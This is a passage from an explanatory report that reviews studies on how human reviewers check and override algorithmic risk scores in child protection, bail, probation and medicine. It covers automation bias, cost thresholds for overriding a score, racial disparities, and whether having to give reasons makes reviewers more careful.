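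In a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate. This is the opposite of what a safeguard should do, and it contrasts with Allegheny, where workers investigated high-risk families at the same rate even when the score was far too low. Reviewers who have nothing to compare a score with may be unable to tell a large error from a small one. Green and Chen also mention earlier experiments in which people trusted algorithms that researchers had described as accurate but that displayed random information.

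### Conditions that go with detection

Reviewers in these studies had very different chances of finding an error.

| Setting | Reviewers | Information beyond the model's inputs | Were there identifiable errors to find? | Evidence of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | Trained call workers | The call itself and the correct records | Yes, in the family's history | Good for scores that were too low, doubtful for false flags |
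| Douglas County meetings | Teams of caseworkers | The current report and local knowledge | Unknown | Not measurable |
| University admissions | Admissions officers | Recommendation letters | No | Not tested |
| Pretrial and loan experiments | Members of the public | None, apart from race and gender in the pretrial task | Only after the outcome | Almost none |

Access to independent information is the best-supported explanation for why some reviewers notice wrong scores. Allegheny's workers could listen to the caller and open the correct records while the software was using false zeros, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this important to the result. Green and Chen's participants had almost no information that the model lacked. But the two studies also differ in participants, tasks and what counts as an error, and nobody in Allegheny tested the effect of withholding the records from some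 workers. The comparison therefore can't prove that access to information made the difference.

Expertise probably helps too. Many of the Allegheny workers had learned to assess reports before the county had a score, so they were used to reading the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who joined later would do as well. An agency could find out by comparing staff hired before and after a tool arrived, allowing for differences in experience. But seniority alone may not protect against automation bias, since the same researchers cite studies that list experience and confidence in one's own decisions among its causes.

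Time matters because reading a file takes longer than reading a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on automated advice, and they think the hotline workers benefited from having time to inspect the records. But time alone is not enough. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report and had plenty of information the tool lacked, but they put much of their effort into explaining why a conflicting score must be mistaken.

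Errors also have to be visible when the reviewer decides. She can check a count of zero earlier investigations against a file that lists six, but she can't check a forecast against an event that hasn't happened yet. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns tasks with an answer that is knowable in principle, such as interpreting a medical scan. Findings from those tasks may not carry over to predictions about people. Reviewers of such predictions are more likely to catch a wrong input or a missing fact than to notice that 40 per cent should have been 30.

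Ellis's judge has experience, but even a longer call would not help her find the dropped trespass case if the officer only repeated that Ellis was "high" risk. The judge would need to hear which answers produced the score, and then somebody would have to check the court register.

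## Do overrides make decisions better?

Whether an override improves a decision depends on how likely the harm is and how serious each kind of error is. A reviewer who estimates a risk more accurately than the model may still have no reason to change the decision.

### When an override pays

Suppose a model rates a case as low risk and a reviewer is thinking of raising it to high. Let *p* be the chance that harm will happen if nobody acts, C_FN the cost of a false negative (a missed harm) and C_FP the cost of a false positive (a false alarm). Leaving the case at low risk has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Raising it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Raising is therefore the cheaper choice when

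*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The reviewer should then raise a case with a 12 per cent chance of harm, even though it will most likely be a false alarm.

The formula assumes that acting on the case prevents the harm. If police patrols prevent only half of the attacks, raising a case avoids only half of C_FN, and the threshold rises from 9 to 17 per cent.

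Lowering a case does more good than harm when *p* is below the same cut-off. If reviewers always knew *p*, there would be no reason to let them raise scores but not lower them. But reviewers make mistakes, and at ten to one, wrongly lowering a case is ten times as bad as wrongly raising one. Raising cases therefore helps on balance if more than 1 in 11 of them would have ended in harm, while lowering cases helps only if more than 10 in 11 would not have. An agency that isn't sure how good its reviewers are needs much less evidence to trust them to raise scores than to lower them.

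This may be why Spanish police officers can raise a woman's VioGén level by hand, while AlgorithmWatch mentions no power to lower it. Allegheny County has a milder version of the rule. Its tool recommends closing some low-risk reports and investigating the highest-risk ones. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that workers can investigate a low-risk report on their own but need a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk one.

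Letting officers raise a risk level but not lower it can do harm that the formula leaves out. According to the Spanish interior ministry, 14 per cent of women rated low reported further harm. If a missed case counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the average woman in that group is above the 9 per cent cut-off, so officers should raise nearly all of them. The police don't have enough patrols for that. A false alarm therefore takes a patrol away from somebody else, which makes C_FP higher than it looks. Officers who can't lower a level also can't free a patrol for a woman who needs it more.

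Errors have different consequences in a bail court, where a false alarm means jail. Suppose Ellis's judge thinks a missed hearing is twice as bad as jailing somebody who would have turned up. Her cut-off is then a 33 per cent risk of a missed hearing. The checklist's 40 per cent estimate would justify setting bail, but the charity's letter lowers his risk to 10 per cent, so she should release him. If she thinks the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent and she should release him with or without the letter. She would then be overriding the legislature's threshold rather than the checklist's estimate.

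Judges may also consider the consequences for themselves. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. One explanation is that a judge could lose her job if a defendant she released commits a crime just before the election, which raises her private C_FN without making the crime any worse for the public.

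### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that reviewers can improve on a score. Its trial began in November 2020 and ran for 17 months in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The tool was similar to Douglas County's and also used no information about the current allegation.

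The researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. A household kept its assignment if somebody reported it again, so the trial compared households whose scores were visible throughout with households whose scores were never visible. The sample was 4,681 children.

Grimon and Mills then checked statewide hospital records for the children. Access to the score reduced later admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, from an average of about 0.17 per child. This reduction was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068), but the reduction in an index combining six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six types before the trial, but they chose how to combine them later. All six types of visit fell, which is reassuring, although most of the estimates were imprecise. There was no detectable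 change in repeat reports or in removals from home, but the trial was too small to detect even large effects on removals.

The teams got these results without following the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they could see it, and they investigated high-scoring children hardly more often than low-scoring ones. But seeing the score changed which children they chose. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent when it hadn't. Children whom teams decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards if the team had seen the score.

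Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. Teams that had the score were more likely to mention siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills think the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated reports, such as those that took a team at least 15 minutes. Any number on the screen, whatever its value, might also have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

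The tool gave a score without a recommendation, so strictly speaking the teams had nothing to override. The closest equivalent was deciding not to investigate a child with a score of 20. Children in this group went on to have a harm index nearly 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams worked without the tool, compared with 0.1 when they had it. Teams therefore became better at choosing which high-risk children not to investigate once they could see that the risk was high, although this difference, too, is only marginally significant (p = 0.070).

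### How to compare the teams with the tool alone

Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. No case in the trial was decided by the tool alone, since state law sometimes requires an investigation regardless of the score. The researchers therefore took the children whose scores the teams could not see, ranked them by score, and assumed that a score-only rule would investigate the top 30 per cent, to match the number of investigations that teams ordered. They then sorted the children into four groups, according to whether the team ordered an investigation and whether the rule would have.

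| Team's decision | Score-only rule | Outcome the researchers used for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | What actually happened to the child |
| Don't investigate | Don't investigate | What actually happened to the child |
| Investigate | Don't investigate | What actually happened, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Don't investigate | Investigate | What actually happened, minus an assumed benefit from an investigation |

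The third row favours the tool because it is based on the assumption that no child would have suffered from losing an investigation. For the fourth row, Grimon and Mills tried a range of assumed benefits from an investigation. Teams with the score did better than the score-only rule unless an investigation was assumed to reduce harm by at least one standard deviation, when the two did about equally well. A benefit that large is hard to believe, since the gap between children who went into foster care and those who didn't was only about half a standard deviation.

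However, the difference between the teams and the score-only rule was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills can reasonably say that the teams probably did better, because their comparison favored the rule, but the trial doesn't prove it. The rule was also easy to improve on. It would disregard a clear first allegation of sexual abuse because the family had no history, a mistake that any team reading the allegation can avoid. An algorithm that used the content of the allegation might have been much harder to outperform.

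There are other reasons not to expect a 21 per cent reduction everywhere. Rhema Vaithianathan and her colleagues developed the tool, and the trial belongs to a research programme that she helps to lead. A study she co-wrote was less encouraging. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examined a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, a similar score was available in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Teams with the score investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent some families to a less intrusive type of assessment. Their decisions on higher-risk reports did not change, and the effects faded over time. Fewer needless investigations are still a benefit, but a score can't keep preventing injuries if teams gradually stop using it.

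### Bail judges against the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against overrides. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, because just counting how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how many of the 80 with the lowest scores would have done so. A judge who overrides only because she wants to release more people does exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison. She does better or worse only if she ranks defendants' risk differently from the algorithm.

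The selective labels problem arises here because some of those 80 defendants were in jail. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's almost random assignment of cases to judges within each shift, which meant that lenient and strict judges had similar defendants. If a judge released nearly everyone below a given score, the outcomes of those released showed roughly how that whole group would behave. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if all the defendants were released.

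The researchers estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' choices increased misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of judges would have done better by picking defendants at random, though the margin of error runs from about 41 to 97 per cent. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among the people the judges released, but the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody. If so, the people the judges detained were on average less likely to commit misconduct than the people they released.

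These results depend on the extrapolation. If the researchers had ignored the random assignment and allowed for every possible outcome for the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. But a more cautious version of their method still gives a share of at least 87 per cent, and the results are similar when they count only violent arrests or weight offences by their cost to society.

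Conditions also made it hard for the judges to find anything the algorithm had missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place over video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and defence lawyers said little. The report did contain facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the defendant's address and details of the charge, but the judges had little chance to check what those facts meant.

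About 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they apparently made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges were also too suspicious of people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

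A court that wanted to let only the better judges override could not reliably identify them, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. Skill does seem to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. Years of experience and a law degree did not predict success. Police work was the only background that made a clear difference, and former officers were less likely to beat the algorithm.

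By contrast, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, another bail study, suggests that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a later analysis in which the recommendations alone produced more errors than the judge, especially false positives. Departing from a tool that recommends too much cash bail is likely to help. However, the experiment involved only one judge, and providing the assessment did not significantly change the judge's rate of false positives or false negatives.

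### Overrides in probation and prisons

Probation and prison staff have overridden risk scores for decades, and their changes often make the scores less accurate. The Canadian study of the Level of Service Inventory found that the tool predicted reoffending less well after staff adjusted its ratings. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) found the same in the US federal probation system, where officers nearly always raised the risk level when they changed it.

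An override can make a prediction less accurate without making the decision worse. Suppose two people each have a 10 per cent chance of reoffending, one by shoplifting and the other by sexual assault. An officer who raises only the second to high risk makes the ratings less accurate, because both people are equally likely to reoffend. But she may be right to supervise the second more closely, because a sexual assault would do much more harm. Staff often raise the risk level of people convicted of sexual offences, so some of the lost accuracy may come from decisions like hers.

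The second person will now be wrongly recorded in the file as likely to reoffend, and a parole board that reads it may keep him in prison for that reason. The officer should leave the estimate at 10 per cent and record separately that she wants closer supervision because of how serious a new offence would be.

### Do overrides widen racial gaps?

In Allegheny County, staff and the tool each seem to have reduced racial disparities that the other would have left. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated was 9 percentage points under the workers and would have been 20 under the score alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical,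 because the county never meant the tool to work without people.

Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children had been 10.9 percentage points and fell by 2.0. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, it had been 5.9 points and fell by 2.7, nearly half. The largest drop was among the highest scores, where the supervisor rule usually applies. This was mainly because workers began to investigate more high-scoring white children, so a smaller gap did not necessarily mean that fewer Black families faced an investigation. The researchers don't claim that the change made children better off, and two of the three built the tool under contract to the county.

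These findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compare workers who used the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with workers who had no tool. Grimon and Mills found a similar pattern in Colorado. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the two rates were about the same. That result needs caution because the trial included only 170 Black children. A score-only rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

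Albright found that in Kentucky, recommendations to be lenient widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This can happen even if each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a rural judge and a city judge each release 30 per cent of defendants without money bail, so there is no racial gap. After the recommendations are introduced, the rural judge releases 60 per cent and the city judge changes nothing. If 80 per cent of white defendants but only 20 per cent of Black defendants appear before the rural judge, the release rate becomes 54 per cent for white defendants and 36 per cent for Black defendants.

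Getting the city judge to follow the recommendation would close that gap, but reminding each judge to be impartial would not. But racial bias may explain some of Kentucky's gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Albright found that judges responded differently to a score depending on the defendant's race.

Stevenson (2018) reached a milder conclusion about Kentucky in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*. She found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention once she allowed for different trends across regions. Albright measured the type of bail that judges set, while Stevenson measured who stayed in jail, and a defendant who has to pay may still find the money. Stevenson also found that the law increased releases only slightly and judges gradually went back to their old habits.

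### Bias, or an aim that the score leaves out?

Virginia gave its judges a risk assessment for sentencing that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk people. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the assessment but also departed from it in systematic ways. It can be hard to tell whether such departures reflect prejudice or a legitimate aim. The study detected no fall in either crime or imprisonment.

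Young people reoffend more, so the assessment tends to rate them as riskier. But according to The Washington Informer, judges systematically kept young offenders out of prison despite their higher risk, probably because courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The judges may agree that a 19-year-old has a higher *p* but think that needless prison does him more damage. In the cost condition, this means a higher C_FP and so a higher cut-off. Someone who looked only at reoffending would miss this difference and call the judges' leniency a mistake.

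Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' departures were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, and they suspect bias. It is hard to think of an acceptable reason to treat prison as less harmful to a Black defendant than to a white one. Still, the association could partly reflect other facts that the judges saw and the researchers didn't.

If youth is the reason for leniency, judges should be about as lenient to a Black 19-year-old as to a white one with the same record, so youth doesn't explain any difference between the two. The law lets a sentencing judge consider punishment and deterrence, so worse predictions don't prove that she made a worse decision. But in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so other goals couldn't justify worse predictions. The researchers also checked whether less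 accurate judges might be trading accuracy for racial fairness, and found that judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, following every recommendation in Virginia would have led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. The legislature might have accepted that because it wanted to imprison fewer low-risk people. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons to imprison them, it may underestimate reoffending.

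### When people and models do better together

When researchers say that human review works, they can mean that people and a model together beat people alone, the model alone, or whichever of those is better. The third is the hardest test. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. There were losses in tasks that involved making decisions, but gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

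The average combines two different results. Using people and AI together tended to work better than either alone when people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Grimon and Mills conclude from this research that people need to be better than the AI at some part of the task and to know which part. Without that knowledge, a reviewer may correct the model where it is right and follow it where it is wrong.

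The Colorado teams and their tool had such a division of labour, because the tool covered only the past and only the teams read the current allegation. The county had deliberately limited the tool's information. This suggests that giving a model more data could make joint decisions worse if reviewers no longer know what they can add. But nobody has tested that in the trial county, and a model with more data might improve decisions by more than the reviewers' contribution does. Green and Chen's online participants, who had almost nothing to add, did worse with a score than the model did alone.

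Differences in what reviewers knew and whether they decided together explain much of the disagreement between the studies. The Colorado teams had important information that the tool lacked, discussed it and had to agree on a decision. Most of the bail judges had only a few extra lines in a report and decided alone. Grimon and Mills found some signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, so the effect of deciding in a group remains uncertain.

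The studies also make different comparisons, so both results could be true. Grimon and Mills's main result comes from comparing teams that had a score with teams that didn't, and it could hold even if most of the teams' departures from the score were mistakes. Angelova and colleagues compare judges who had the algorithm with the algorithm alone, and those judges might have done even worse without it.

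Outside these two settings, giving people a score has mostly had small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 criminal justice studies, which found that imprisonment and reoffending fell modestly after risk assessment was introduced. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. From their own review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, partly because judges override them so often.

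The charity's letter gives Ellis's judge the kind of information that the Colorado teams had and most of the bail judges lacked, and she can phone the charity to confirm it. If she overrides the score because of Ellis's out-of-state accent, or because another judge's defendant committed a murder last week, the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city suggests that she should have followed the score.

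## Does having to give reasons make reviewers check more carefully?

A judge who wants to override a score because she dislikes a defendant's accent will not give that reason on the form. She may write "flight risk", which sounds respectable and is quick to write, or she may realize that she has no good reason and follow the score. Another judge, who has the charity's letter and a sound reason to release Ellis, may set bail anyway because the call is nearly over and following the score requires no explanation.

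Requiring reviewers to give reasons can make them think more, discourage them from overriding the score, or lead them to write stock phrases. Only more thought would improve decisions, and the number of completed forms doesn't show whether reviewers thought more.

### How to tell more thought from fewer overrides

Suppose Calder's clerks review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong, and override 40 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. Calder then requires a written reason for every override. The table gives invented figures for what might happen next.

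| | Before the rule | Clerks think harder | Clerks avoid overriding | Clerks use stock phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of the 100 wrong recommendations | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Overrides of the 900 right recommendations | 20 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Override rate | 6% | 7% | 2.4% | 6% |
| Share of overrides that were corrective | 67% | 86% | 83% | 67% |
| Errors after review | 80 | 50 | 84 | 80 |

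Clerks who avoid overriding are no better at spotting wrong recommendations than before. Their sensitivity (*d′*) is still about 1.8, but they need stronger evidence before they override. Of the overrides they still make, 83 per cent correct a wrong recommendation, because they no longer make the doubtful ones. A manager who reads only the override records would conclude that the rule had improved the clerks' judgement, although the number of errors has risen.

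To tell these results apart, Calder needs seeded cases and a comparable group of clerks who don't have to give reasons. The wording of the reasons is a clue that takes less work to get. Calder could remove the case numbers from 50 explanations and ask somebody to match each one to its file. That person could match "Payslip shows 2,900 euros, application says 290" to one applicant, but not "professional judgement", which would fit any file.

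### Accountability in simulated flights

Psychologists have mostly studied a broader kind of pressure, in which people know beforehand that they will have to answer for how they perform. Much of this work uses simulated flights, where automation bias is easy to produce. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had a computerised aid that announced events and gave instructions. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce six events, they missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without an aid missed 0.18. When the aid gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, the students followed an average of 3.92.

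Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They made some participants answerable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors of omission and commission. The benefit presumably depends on what people have to answer for, so a bank that questions its clerks only about how many files they finish shouldn't expect the same result.

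*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result for 52 students who used an automated aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

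Professional pilots responded less to being held accountable. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, imposing accountability had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more. That feeling was not randomly assigned, so conscientious pilots may have been more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Most pilots may also have already felt responsible for the aircraft, so imposing accountability added little. If so, requiring reasons may improve checking more among indifferent reviewers than among careful ones.

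### Answering for the process or for the result

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of this research by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, concludes that accountability encourages careful thought only under particular conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. Their audience should be well informed and interested in accuracy, and they should not know its views. The audience should also ask how they reached the decision rather than what the outcome was.

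Ellis's judge can improve how she makes decisions but has little control over whether defendants turn up. If she is held accountable for their attendance, her safest choice is to keep Ellis in jail, where he can't miss a hearing. If she is instead held accountable for checking the court register, she can protect herself by checking it and still release him.

Timing matters because people tend to look for arguments that support decisions they have already made. A box that asks for reasons after the judge clicks "override" encourages her to defend that choice. It may still affect later cases, because once she expects the box, she may look for a reason before deciding.

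Having to give reasons to someone whose views are known can lead to worse decisions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people sometimes make poorer decisions when they anticipate what a third party would prefer. If Calder's clerks know that their manager likes the model, they can please him by agreeing with its scores.

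### What doctors write when they override drug alerts

Hospitals have the largest body of recorded overrides. Their prescribing software warns a doctor when a new drug may be unsafe given the patient's allergies, other medicines or kidney function. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Many systems prompt doctors who override to choose a reason from a list, sometimes with space for free text.

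*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies and estimates that doctors override 79.8 per cent of alerts about drug interactions. The review has not yet been peer reviewed. The share of overrides that experts judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2 per cent in one study to more than 90 per cent in another. Only five of the studies examined what happened to patients.

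*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, suggests that the type of alert explains part of this range. Experts judged 63 to 100 per cent of allergy alert overrides appropriate, compared with 0 to 95 per cent for drug interaction alerts. Experts within a study usually agreed closely, so careless rating is an unlikely cause of the spread. The hospitals used different software on different patients, and each research team wrote its own criteria.

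These judgements also depend partly on the reasons doctors give. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts counted an override as appropriate if the doctor's stated reason was acceptable and the patient's records and the guidelines supported it. Experts might therefore judge a correct override inappropriate because the doctor picked a poor reason.

Many of the recorded reasons contain very little information about the patient. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode about 4.2 million alerts. They selected no reason for 37.7 per cent. The most common choice, at 43.3 per cent, was "physician approved override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors typed something in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and 68 per cent of those entries were meaningless characters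 such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Only about one override in a thousand had an intelligible comment, and some of those comments were as uninformative as "allowed by doctor".

Even a sensible reason for an override may carry little information. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, a study of primary care, experts found 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate because the drug combinations put patients at risk of harm such as seizures or dangerously low blood pressure. The most common reason doctors gave in the sample was "will monitor as recommended", at 43.9 per cent. A hospital could check whether they did by looking for the blood test or follow-up visit that should come next. Doctors added their own explanation in only 3.6 per cent of cases.

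*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023, about 11 on average for each patient who had any. Doctors overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent of those about milder ones, which suggests that the recorded severity of the reaction made very little difference to what they did. "Interaction noted, will take precautions" made up 42.8 per cent of the reasons they gave.

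Doctors may override most drug interaction alerts because they are inattentive, or because nearly all the alerts are false. Data from a large teaching hospital give some support to the second explanation. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors there overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Nearly half of all the alerts came from a single combination of two types of blood thinner. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of them, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable, unless the pharmacists were as tired of the alerts as the doctors were.

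Doctors sometimes explain their overrides properly. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerns high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors overrode 742 alerts and entered 98 comments. Common themes were that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, that another physician was responsible, and that the recommendation was wrong. Comments like these could help improve the alert. The system fired only 1,243 times in total, and doctors may be more willing to explain a decision when they aren't asked for reasons dozens of times a day.

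Doctors still override alerts when they have to pick a reason. But these studies have no comparison group without the requirement, so they can't show whether doctors would otherwise have overridden more, or whether reading the list made any of them reconsider. Their strongest evidence is that doctors give stock phrases as reasons. They are also a poor guide to how a judge who sees a few scores a day would behave, since a score is less likely to be a nuisance to her and she can't dismiss it with one click.

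### Judging before the machine answers

If reasons written afterwards come too late, an institution can ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing her the machine's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Gajos and colleagues, 2021) compared three cognitive forcing designs with two ordinary kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 199 people. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions. People least liked the designs that reduced this most, so busy staff might look for ways around them.

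A more recent medical trial found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 48 participants, whom they call physicians although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system also classified each recording. The researchers described it as 96 per cent accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, and finally 0. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half answered before seeing the AI's classification and could then change their answer.

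Participants got 81 per cent of the first ten recordings right and 58 per cent of the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so every correct answer on those was an override. Participants who saw the AI's answer first overrode it 65 per cent of the time, while those who judged first did so 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

The second group could have done better by keeping their own answers. Their unaided accuracy held steady throughout, but they changed many correct answers to match the AI. Participants lost confidence in their own answers before they lost trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 per cent was the reason. Only 12.5 per cent reported afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI's decline.

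The experiment doesn't show that an early judgement is useless, though it won't help a reviewer who abandons it as soon as the machine gives a different answer. The group that judged first did no worse overall than the other group, and the difference in the last block could have another cause, because the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture there. Participants also had no patient to examine or other records to consult. Green and Chen's online participants did slightly better when they made an estimate first, but they had a fairly good model throughout.

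### Telling doctors which answers to doubt

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI. About 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version did not, so the course didn't fully protect them.

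Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested nudges instead. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red rating produced by three other AI models. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to graded the answers. The physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

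The trial is encouraging, but it did not test the effect of asking doctors for reasons. The lights gave doctors new information about which answers to distrust, and Qazi and colleagues' design can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. The lights also depend on the other models being right when ChatGPT is wrong. If all four learned the same mistake from similar data, a doctor would see a green light beside a bad recommendation.

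### When the machine supplies the reasons

Reviewers who have to explain their decisions will look for help, and an AI system can now write them a fluent explanation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied how such explanations affect reviewers' judgement. They asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 entries in a competition for ideas on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

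For objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. For subjective ones, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and experts were just as susceptible as everybody else. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found that people followed the AI more when it explained itself but made no better decisions than people who saw only its recommendation. (The paper's figure of 19 points for agreement compares all screeners who had AI with those who worked alone, so it is not the effect of the rationale.)

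Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations improved screeners' decisions when given alone, but not when given with rationales, because screeners then rejected more ideas that an independent expert panel would have kept. The researchers conclude that screeners relied on the persuasive text instead of checking the ideas independently. An expert panel can also be wrong about an unusual idea, but this one had assessed the entries in more depth.

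However, Lane and colleagues tracked screeners' mouse clicks and found that those who looked more closely at a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it had a rationale. These screeners may have found a flaw in the text, or they may have disagreed first and then looked for support.

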